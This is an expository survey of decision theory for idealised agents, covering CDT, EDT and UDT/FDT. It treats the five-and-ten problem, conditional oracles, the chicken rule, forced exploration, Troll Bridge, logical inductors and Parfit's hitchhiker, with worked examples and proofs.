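CDT answers the five-and-ten problem directly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains how, using Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent finds the node for its action, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the node to "take the $10", and follows the arrows leading out. The result is $10 whatever probability the agent gave to taking the $10, because the calculation never divides by that probability.

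The drawback is that the agent has to reason about a world in which something else goes wrong. If its program and the laws of nature determine that it takes the $5, then a world with the same past in which it takes the $10 either violates one of those laws or contains a program that doesn't output what its code implies. This makes no difference to the choice between the banknotes, because the money doesn't depend on how the action came about. It matters when the payoff depends on the laws or on how the program works.

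Arif Ahmed devised an example in which a scientist must endorse or deny a deterministic theory L. The scientist is almost certain that L is true and only wants to be right. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest world in which someone acts differently matches ours until just before the act, when a small miracle breaks our laws. So if L is true and the scientist endorses it, L is false in the nearest world where the scientist denies it, and denying it would also have been right. If the scientist instead denies L, endorsing it would have been right only if L is true in the nearest world where the scientist endorses it. In that case L must be false in our world, because the two worlds share a past and L would otherwise have led to the same endorsement in both. The denial is then right as well. Denying L would therefore be right whenever endorsing it would, so CDT permits the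 denial however strong the evidence for L.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, modify CDT to allow impossible worlds, in which the laws and the past determine one act and the agent performs another. (Timothy L. Williamson is not the Williamson of the coin-flipping argument.) The laws then stay fixed whatever the scientist does, so the value of endorsing L equals the scientist's confidence in L. They also offer a version without impossible worlds, in which the bet is about whether L holds in the actual world. The modification gives the right answer in Ahmed's case, but the agent must reason about inconsistent worlds and decide which inconsistencies are the mildest.

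Adam Elga built a proof from this difficulty by adding a second bet, in which a large prize depends on a past state that, together with L, would make the agent raise its hand. Keeping the hand down earns a small bonus either way. CDT normally recommends taking the bonus, because the agent can't change the past. Elga proved that no way of supposing an act supports both taking the bonus and betting on L in the first problem, if contradictory combinations of law, past and act keep probability zero under the supposition. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the two bets offer different prizes. Thinking about the prizes can change what the agent expects to do, and therefore its other beliefs, so the same probabilities needn't apply to both bets. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes instead that an agent should evaluate each option by assuming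 that the option is compatible with the facts the agent's decision doesn't affect. On this view, the agent should use EDT when it assumes that those facts determine its action.

Soares and Fallenstein add a more practical objection. A computer's action results from many transistors switching, so someone has to decide which part of the model to treat as the action. Suppose the machine might overheat, and some actions take more computation than others. A model that treats the action as a single node leaves out the detail the agent would need to predict the overheating.

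### Is a deliberating agent ever certain of its choice?

Another reply is that the zero never arises, because an agent that is still deciding can't be certain what it will do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended versions of this claim, known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) separates a weak thesis, that the agent can't give its own options probability zero or one, from a strong one, that it can't give them probabilities at all. The weak thesis alone would let EDT evaluate every option, but under the strong thesis the ratio formula would not give a value even to the option the agent goes on to choose.

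Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, sets out Spohn and Levi's argument from betting. The odds at which someone will bet on an event normally show how likely they think it is. But a driver who can win $100 by betting on taking the tunnel may place the bet and then take the tunnel to collect the money. The appeal of doing so depends on how much the driver dislikes the tunnel, so the bet doesn't show how likely the driver thought taking it was. Spohn and Levi also hold that this probability would be of no use in making the choice.

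Rabinowicz disputes the thesis. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rejects the main arguments for it and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* defends a core of the thesis but attributes some of the dispute to different uses of words such as "credence". The betting argument shows at most that bets are a poor way to measure an agent's beliefs about its own choices, not that the agent has no such beliefs.

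Certainty also seems reasonable in some cases. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) imagines a choice between a donut and a year of torture, and suggests that someone might have no chance of choosing the torture. For an ideal Bayesian agent, certainty can be unavoidable. Such an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own program and inputs, it also knows what the program will output, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

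Real agents are imperfect and might always have some chance of choosing badly, so they may never be certain to reject an option. Pruss finds this answer only partly satisfying, because decision theorists also want to describe ideal agents. Good's theorem, for example, states that under some independence conditions, more information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational agent's choice. This is false of imperfect agents, who may use the information badly. The theorem requires an agent that is certain to maximise expected utility, but the options such an agent rejects have no defined value. Pruss thinks one could probably extend the theorem to the limiting case of agents that get ever closer to perfect, but would prefer not to need this.

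A positive probability also doesn't guarantee a sensible value. In Pruss's wagers, an agent that is 99 per cent sure of its perfect rationality gives taking the first wager a probability of 1 per cent. The conditional expectation is now well defined but still $1.50. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95 per cent.

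Soares and Fallenstein's main example is an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do many other harmful things as well. Conditional on going right, the agent expects disaster, so it goes left without ever considering where the right path leads. They conclude that zero probabilities are only part of EDT's problem, because even when a conditional probability is defined, it may reflect what would cause the agent to act strangely instead of what the action would cause.

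### EDT with conditional oracles

Taylor observes that the bad solution to the five-and-ten problem is extremely unstable, because the agent's conditional expectations become exactly right as soon as it gives any positive probability to taking the $10. Taylor's version of EDT uses this instability to rule out the bad solution.

The construction begins with a finite set of programs that always halt and output 0 or 1. They can toss coins and consult a conditional oracle, which compares two conditional probabilities. The oracle takes four programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and reports whether m₁ is more likely to output 1 given that n₁ does than m₂ is given that n₂ does. The programs' behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, so Taylor considers a probability distribution Q over all the possible oracles. One distribution, Q′, answers correctly about another, Q, if every oracle to which Q′ gives positive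 probability reports "yes" when

P(m₁ and n₁) × P(n₂) > P(m₂ and n₂) × P(n₁)

and "no" when the inequality goes the other way, with the probabilities calculated from Q. This is the comparison of two ratios with the divisions multiplied out. If P(n₁) is zero, both sides are zero, so either answer is allowed.

Taylor constrains those answers using fully mixed distributions, which give every possible oracle positive probability. Under such a distribution, a program that outputs 1 for at least one oracle does so with positive probability. Taylor then takes sequences of fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, … that converge to Q, and pairs each with a second sequence Q₁′, Q₂′, …, where Qₙ′ answers correctly about Qₙ. If the second sequence also converges, its limit is an acceptable set of answers about Q, and so is any weighted average of such limits. Q is reflective if it is an acceptable set of answers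 about itself.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective distribution exists. The theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded and convex set a collection of its points. If each collection is nonempty and convex, and the rule is closed under limits, some point belongs to its own collection. The distributions over finitely many oracles form such a set. Mixing Q with a shrinking share of a fully mixed distribution shows that each collection is nonempty. Taking weighted averages makes each collection convex, and the use of limits closes the rule.

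In the five-and-ten problem, the agent asks the oracle which bill gives it a better chance of winning, where taking the $10 counts as winning and taking the $5 as losing. Under any fully mixed distribution, the agent has some chance of taking each bill. Its chance of winning is 1 given that it takes the $10 and 0 given that it takes the $5, so a correct answer always favours the $10. Limits and averages of distributions that always favour the $10 do too. A reflective distribution must be one of these, so the agent takes the $10 with probability 1.

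None of the fully mixed distributions in the sequence is reflective, because under each one the agent sometimes takes the $5 even though the correct choice is the $10. The agent relies on oracles that are slightly wrong but get closer and closer to being right. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, in which each player's strategy must hold up against small mistakes by the others. The approach also avoids asking whether a probability is exactly zero. Taylor warns that such questions can lead to paradoxes, because a program could take an action exactly when the probability that it takes that action is zero.

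### Failures in sequential problems

Taylor handled choices among three or more actions by splitting the agent into a chain of two-way choosers, and proved that this works in a version of the problem with an extra $15 prize. Taylor later reported a case where it fails. The first chooser can end the problem with utility 0 or pass control to a second chooser, who can take 1/2 or 1. The agent should pass and then take 1, but it can settle on passing and then taking 1/2.

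For example, suppose that in the nearby distributions the second chooser takes 1/2 nearly always and 1 with a small probability ε. When the second chooser is set to take 1/2, the first always passes except for a vanishing chance of a slip, but when the second is set to take 1, the first ends the problem three times in four. Taking 1 is then worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4, less than the 1/2 from the other option. The first chooser ends the problem with a probability of about 3ε/4, which goes to zero in the limit. The second chooser still avoids taking 1, as if the first had threatened to end the problem in response, even though the first has no reason to make this threat and never carries it out.

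Taylor suggested a direct construction that lets queries return more than two answers, but still considered the problem serious for sequential decisions and for games in which several players share the same payoff. Discussion of the proposal also raised the more general complaint that the limit gives every action a conditional value without ensuring that agents behave sensibly in the rare cases that define it. One suggested remedy would require that, even conditional on other agents doing something unlikely, an agent never takes a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in every possible case. Taylor's construction doesn't guarantee this.

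### Two ways of trembling

The value of an untaken action can depend on which trembles the agent imagines. A comment on Demski (2019), in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, assigns values to the cosmic-ray example. The left path is worth 0, the right path is worth −10, and damage by a ray subtracts another 1,000. The right path is therefore worth −10 if the agent takes it as an experiment and −1,010 if the agent takes it because of a ray. The agent should go left whichever tremble it imagines.

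If the right path is worth +10 instead, the trembles determine the choice. Let s be the probability that the agent goes right through a harmless slip, and d the probability that it goes right because of damage. Conditional on going right, its expected utility is

10 − 1,000 × d/(s + d).

| Probability of a slip | Probability of damage | Limiting value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1/n² | 10 |
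| 1/n | 1/n | −490 |
| 1/n² | 1/n | −990 |

In each row, the probability of going right tends to zero as n grows, so all three sequences converge to an agent that is certain to go left. That agent concludes that it should go right if we use the first sequence, but it still goes left if we use either of the others. The two options are equally good when slips are 99 times as likely as damage. If the agent wants to know what the right-hand path is like for an agent in working order, it should use the first sequence, but the definition of a limit does not determine which sequence to use.

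### Do EDT and CDT agree in the limit?

In 2018 Demski argued that EDT and CDT assign the same values to actions once limits define the missing conditionals. The argument makes four assumptions:

1. Both theories work from the same network of variables. CDT reads its arrows as causes, and EDT uses only the probabilities.
2. Every action has positive probability, or the agent defines its conditional probabilities as limits of cases where it does.
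3. While deciding, the agent knows its own mixed strategy, meaning the probability with which it will take each action.
4. Nothing influences the action except this strategy.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) can value an action differently only if the action is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Let z be such a fact, a the action and D the agent's strategy. EDT weights z by P(z | a, D), while CDT weights it by P(z | D). If D alone influences a, an agent that already knows D learns nothing more about z from a, so the two weights are equal and both theories give the action the same value.

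The first assumption seems fair in a well-understood problem, since otherwise the two theories address different questions. A critic can reply that agents with limited reasoning may have causal beliefs that don't fit their other beliefs, or that some situations have no reasonable causal structure. Demski accepts that agents must cope with inconsistent beliefs, but doesn't think such problems are a good way to compare the theories.

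The second assumption originally required the agent to take every action with at least some small probability. This requirement was unlikely to persuade anyone whose reason for preferring CDT was that EDT can't evaluate actions with probability zero. Taylor's use of limits removed the requirement, but Demski concedes that CDT's defenders still need a reason to define their own counterfactuals by the same limits.

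The third raises the question of whether an agent can know its strategy and still find it best. Demski cites Taylor's existence theorem as evidence that it can. Many philosophers accept that the two theories agree for agents with perfect self-knowledge, but think a theory of rational choice should also cover agents without it.

Demski considers the fourth assumption the shakiest. The cosmic ray violates it by influencing the action without going through the strategy. Demski defends the assumption by arguing that an agent learns causes by experimenting, and can't run a proper experiment if something else influences its choices. One critic raised the case of two identical deterministic agents, far apart, who receive the same information. Their actions match perfectly, but neither can cause the other. Demski answered that an agent should regard itself as controlling its exact copy through logical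 causation. This saves the agreement by changing what CDT means, since the usual version treats the copy's action as fixed.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* tries to show that an agent loses money if its causal and conditional expectations differ. In one problem, Death has predicted which of two places a traveller will choose and is waiting there. The traveller chooses each with probability 1/2. CDT treats Death's location as fixed, so it gives the traveller an even chance of surviving in either place. A bookmaker offers a bet, to be accepted together with the choice, that costs 1 and pays 3 if the traveller survives. Under CDT, its expected gain is 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 1/2, so the traveller accepts. Right after choosing, the traveller conditions on the choice and is sure of dying, so accepts 1/2 in return for agreeing to pay 3 if they survive. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the traveller, having paid 1 and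 received 1/2, loses 1/2 whatever happens.

A commenter objected that this doesn't work in the cosmic-ray case, because a bet large enough to tempt the agent to go right would make that its best action, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage. Demski responded with much smaller bets, one before the decision and one during it, that made the agent lose about a millionth of a unit of utility. But Demski acknowledged that, for a fixed gap between the two expectations, the possible loss is proportional to the action's probability. If the action has probability zero, the bookmaker can't win anything, so the argument doesn't constrain what a CDT agent believes about it.

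## Does forced exploration give sound counterfactuals?

Undefined conditional probabilities would not arise if an agent had some chance of taking every action. Taylor's conditional oracles achieve this only in the limit, through nearby agents that sometimes take actions by mistake. Two other methods change the agent's own behavior. With random exploration, the agent occasionally takes an action that looks inferior. The chicken rule makes it take any action that it has proved, or is certain, it will not take.

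### How the chicken rule blocks spurious proofs

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that searches for proofs can end up taking the $5 because Löb's theorem lets it prove that taking the $10 would earn nothing. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

The theorem guarantees that a sentence has a proof in a formal system if the system can prove that having a proof would make the sentence true. A common system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Applying the theorem to 0 = 1 shows that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

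Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published an agent that uses the chicken rule, an idea of Vladimir Nesov's. The agent works in three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that PA proves the action would bring.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff found.

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 earns $0. PA can also easily prove that taking the $10 earns $10. Since the agent can't earn both amounts, PA could then prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. But step 1 would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, the spurious proof that taking the $10 earns $0 doesn't exist, and the agent never has to act on step 1.

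Slepnev's agent consults a halting oracle to find out whether a proof exists. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops, which no real program can do for every case.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved that some form of the chicken rule is unavoidable for a class of similar agents. These agents check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves every "if" statement about taking it, so the agent records whichever payoff it checks first. An agent that checks $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill will take the $5. If the agent always checked the highest possible payoff first, any action that PA ruled out would look best, and the agent would take it. This order has the same effect as the chicken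 rule, and Benson-Tilsen showed that no other order guarantees the best choice for all possible actual payoffs.

Even so, Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing, because it works by limiting the agent's knowledge of itself. An agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. And if the agent assigns probabilities to sentences, the rule of taking any action with probability zero may only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal.

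### Exploring at random

An agent that learns from experience can use random exploration instead. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, an agent that picks a bill at random in 2 per cent of rounds takes the $10 at least once per hundred rounds on average, and soon learns what it is worth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. They suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which amounts to a chicken rule with a threshold above zero.

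The zeros can return if the agent finds out whether it is exploring. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* discusses problems with a predictor that can't tell when the agent explores. One remedy is for the agent to decide early in its reasoning whether to explore. But it may later work out that it isn't exploring, and it then gives some actions probability zero. It can keep its conditional probabilities defined by ignoring the observation that revealed this, but it then loses everything else it could have learned from that observation.

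Exploration can also be disastrous. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post, gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If the agent explores rarely to limit such risks, its estimates get worse. A conditional probability is a ratio, so any error in the numerator is divided by the probability of the action. For an action taken 1 per cent of the time, an error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1 in the conditional probability.

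More data doesn't help if exploratory actions have different consequences from ordinary ones. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might pay off, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. An agent whose policy is to steal won't get the job. If the agent learns the value of stealing from its random thefts, it will overestimate how well a policy of stealing would do.

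### Troll Bridge

A problem devised by Sam Eisenstat shows that the chicken rule can produce bad counterfactuals. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents it as a story. An agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for not crossing. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. What counts as a dumb reason depends on how the agent makes decisions.

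In the first version, the agent uses PA to prove what each action would pay and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that B has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has proved that crossing pays +10 or 0.
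3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also check the computation that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent does. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B has a proof, B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof.

The agent finds this proof, and a proof that staying pays 0, so it stays.

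Demski doesn't object to the refusal in this version. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its reason for refusing is strange, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that weighs risks seems able to avoid the problem, because it can consider PA very probably consistent and cross on that basis. In the second version, the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses. If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned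 probability 0 to crossing.

1. Suppose that B has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so if its expected utility conditional on crossing is defined, it is −10. Staying pays 0, so the agent didn't cross because crossing looked better.
3. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
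5. So if B has a proof, B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof.

The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays.

The size of the loss hardly matters to this argument. Step 2 needs only that an explosion is worse than staying, so the agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. Let q be the probability that the bridge explodes if the agent crosses. With a loss of a millionth, crossing has an expected utility of 10(1 − q) − 0.000001q, which is positive unless q is above about 99.99999 per cent. But the agent's proof sets q to 1, so the agent refuses however small a probability it gives to its logic being inconsistent.

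The chicken rule gives crossing a nonzero probability, so the conditional expectation is well defined. But this agent crosses only when the rule has been triggered and the agent's logic has failed. This is the same as the cosmic-ray problem, except that the agent's logic has failed instead of its circuits being damaged.

One critic noted that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does in a tie. Demski answered that if the agent crosses when the two values are equal, the troll can treat a tie as another dumb reason to cross, and the same proof works. Giving up the chicken rule would avoid this problem but allow spurious proofs again, which Demski considers much more common.

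### Decision theories built on logical inductors

The agent in the second version knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for reasoning without that knowledge. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about long computations and about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. It works like a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, it might price a share in "the trillionth digit of π is 7" at ten cents until it has calculated the digit.

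The simplest decision theory built on an inductor takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that such an agent can keep taking $5 forever when it could take $10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The prices follow these bets, so the agent takes the $5. The bet about the $5 was accurate, and the bet about the $10 is cancelled because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Benson-Tilsen worked out a different baseline scheme for inductors but thought it probably had spurious counterfactuals too.

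A reader suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that each action has at least some small probability. The reply was that the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, so it isn't enough for the market to assign that action some probability.

With exploration, the agent learns to take the $10 in all but a small share of rounds. But it can take an action either because it chose to or because it was forced to explore, and a predictor may respond to only one of these reasons. Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice. The agent keeps the bill it takes and gets a much larger reward if the predictor predicts it will take the $5. The predictor has the same information as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore.

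For example, suppose the reward is $100 times the predicted probability that the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the bill it favours less in 1 per cent of rounds.

| Usual choice | Reward for the prediction | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

In both rows, the agent learns from experience that taking the $10 earns $5 more, so it settles on the $10 and gets $11 in most rounds, when it could have had $104. A defender of CDT can say that taking the $10 is correct, because the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses. But an agent that could choose its habits beforehand would make a habit of taking the $5. The same kind of learning leads an agent to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is trying to imitate it, because its random defections don't affect what the opponent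 predicts.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns facts the agent already knows. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if a powerful predictor, which doesn't know the bit, expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 if the bit turns out to be 0. Once it knows the bit is 0, it can no longer get the reward, so it takes the $10. A Bayesian agent can avoid this by using its prior to choose a whole policy. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same with a logical inductor, which has no such prior.

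Inductors also fail Troll Bridge. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. According to Demski, who states the result without writing out the proof, the agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time. Then it finds the argument based on Löb's theorem and stops crossing, because a proof overrides any amount of experience in an inductor.

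### Is the problem unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that a troll can defeat almost any learner. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of its exploration method, whether that method is acting at random, deliberately overrating untried actions, or adding a bonus for the information an action would provide. An agent that starts with a low opinion of crossing may then never learn that the bridge is otherwise safe. The post compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial and concludes that no agent should be expected to do well in an environment that punishes experiments. It makes an exception for Thompson sampling, but a commenter pointed out that this method also randomises, and the author agreed that a troll could target a variant of it.

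This is a good defence of agents that explore at random, but a weaker one for the second version of Troll Bridge, where the agent never explores. Demski also notes that a learner that does no logical reasoning will cross if it starts with a high enough estimate of crossing's value. The agent in Troll Bridge refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

*Musings on Exploration* rejects forced exploration because it risks irreversible mistakes. It recommends that an agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, as AIXI does. An agent with a bad prior might then avoid a harmless action forever, so the post suggests that the agent ask a human early on when it suspects a trap. A commenter replied that some traps give no warning, so no agent can be sure of avoiding them all.

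Another reply is that the agent's refusal to cross makes sense. One reader of *Troll Bridge* put the agent's reasoning roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and I should stay.

Demski came to accept that this might be sound for the agent that needs proofs, but not for the one that weighs risks. In a chess example that illustrates the difference, a player sees that risking the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player would be wrong to reject the move on the grounds that only poor players risk their queens and a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The player may use independent evidence about their own skill, but can't treat the move as evidence of incompetence if the only thing wrong with it is that an incompetent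 player would fail to follow it up. Likewise, the agent that weighs risks has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb, let alone to be completely certain of it.

Another commenter gave what seems to be the best explanation of what goes wrong. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic has failed, and should expect an explosion. The agent's conditional probabilities are correct for that observer. But an agent that is still deciding needs to know what crossing would cause, so it has to ignore what crossing would reveal about its own reasoning.

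### Letting counterfactuals disagree with proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski tries to build this distinction into a decision theory. The starting point is a permissive form of CDT in which an agent's counterfactual beliefs are almost as free as a Bayesian's prior. The main constraint is that they must be right about the action the agent actually takes. If the agent believes crossing would give it +10, and it crosses, it must get +10. The agent needs no chicken rule, because it doesn't calculate these beliefs by conditioning on its actions.

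This agent can cross the bridge, but letting its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones conflicts with Demski's earlier Dutch-book argument that the two should match. Demski proposes that they should match in the real world but may differ in hypothetical situations. Suppose both expectations for crossing are +10. If B had a proof, the conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at +10. The agent would then cross because it expected to gain by it, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. B would be false even though it had a proof, so step 5 of the argument fails and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent therefore never gets a proof of B, and its two expectations remain equal, so a bookmaker can't exploit it.

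The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. But it would then punish every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT agents don't cross. No agent could get across, so failing to cross would no longer count against any decision theory.

The proposal is much less developed than the chicken rule, for which Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen gave full proofs. Demski wrote in 2021 that no one had yet concretely constructed any of the possible ways out. The proposal mainly lacks a learning rule that would make the two kinds of expectation agree. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem a perfect predictor puts $10 in a large box only if it expects the agent to leave a small box containing $1. An agent that takes only the large box gets $10, but it may keep believing that it would have got $11 by taking both. Since it took only one box, nothing it observes contradicts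 this belief.

Demski considers replacing these beliefs with a new kind of conditional bet. The bet would be refunded if the agent didn't take the action, and its price wouldn't automatically follow a proof such as the proof of B. This would mean giving up the ratio formula even for actions with positive probability. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because if it is certain not to take an action, every bet on that action's results will be refunded and the bet's price will carry no information.

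A simpler way to get the agent to cross in Troll Bridge is to weaken the link between proofs and its beliefs. One variant of the logical inductor caps how much traders can bet, so the agent may still disbelieve a sentence after seeing its proof. The argument against crossing then fails at the step where a proof of B is supposed to change the agent's mind, and the agent crosses. Demski finds this unprincipled, because tightening the link would make the agent's beliefs more accurate but its decision worse.

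## What should an agent do on seeing what its policy or design rules out?

An agent that plans ahead also has to decide how to respond to observations it is certain it won't make. Suppose it chooses a complete plan f in advance, where f(o) is its response to observation o. The plan's expected utility is the sum over all observations

V(f) = Σ p(o) × U(o, f(o)).

If p(o) is zero, the term for o is zero whatever the response, so every response to o is equally good. For example, suppose an agent is sure a coin won't land on its edge, and it holds a ticket that pays $10 if the coin does. The agent is indifferent between planning to cash the ticket in that case and planning to throw it away. A ranked list of distributions would break the tie if one of them gave the edge a positive probability.

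The agent could instead choose its response after the observation. This works if the agent learns everything relevant from the observation, as with the coin on its edge. Otherwise it needs conditional probabilities that its prior doesn't determine.

The indifference also assumes that the response has no effect on whether the observation occurs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, mention mutually assured destruction, in which a country prevents attacks by threatening to retaliate. If the threat always works, an attack has probability zero, so the retaliation doesn't lower the plan's expected utility. But the choice still matters, because a country that planned not to retaliate would be attacked. Game theorists often exclude such threats by requiring players to choose their best response even after moves they were sure wouldn't happen.

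### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem due to the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to town only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 on arrival, and her predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. If being left in the desert counts as 0, the two plans are worth

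- paying: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010
- refusing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

Paying is the better plan whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent. But once the agent is in town, paying gains it nothing and loses it $1,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. The driver can foresee this, so she leaves most CDT and EDT agents in the desert.

With a perfect driver, paying is worth 999,000 and refusing is worth 0, but it is no longer clear what the driver predicts. An agent that always refuses never reaches town, so the driver would have to predict what it would do in a contradictory situation. As *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out, anything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both that this agent would pay and that it would refuse.

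Giving the predictor a tiny chance of error removes the contradiction. The post imagines a driver who draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. An agent that refuses to pay could then reach town. But the post notes that an agent might reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, so adding the chance of error answers a slightly different question.

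### Policies as maps from inputs to outputs

The post's own solution replaces the impossible situation with an impossible input:

1. Take an agent that can reach town, such as one that always pays, and list what it would observe on the way.
2. Give those observations as input to the agent that refuses.
3. Treat its output as what it would do in town.

A program does something with any input, even if it only crashes. The driver's prediction is therefore well defined, and an agent can have a policy for what to do once it arrives in town, even if that policy keeps it from ever getting there.

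Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, already treats policies this way, as *A Short Note on UDT* acknowledges. Demski and colleagues describe two versions. UDT 1.0 takes one observation o at a time and chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(utility | my policy responds to o with a).

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once. Both use the agent's prior and don't update on o, so they never divide by the probability of o.

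This changes what the agent does after learning that something is false. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives tails probability zero, so it refuses to pay. A UDT agent still counts the $100 and pays. But if the prior gives an observation probability zero, and nothing else depends on how the agent responds to it, a UDT agent is indifferent between responses, like any other agent that plans in advance.

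In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision function had a different output, which would also change any accurate prediction of that output. They prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies. Since a function's output is a mathematical fact, the agent has to reason about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask how to condition on a program giving an output that it doesn't give. That event has probability zero, like the driver's choice of the tunnel, so an agent faces the same problem when it reasons about its own actions.

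One commenter on *A Short Note on UDT* objected to replacing impossible situations with inputs. They argued that an observation matters because it describes a world that might be real, and that using it only to look up a response ignores this meaning. The author replied that the input isn't arbitrary, because every agent that can reach town would interpret it as "I am in town". Reasoning about the contradictory situation itself would require a logic that tolerates contradictions and a justification for choosing that logic.

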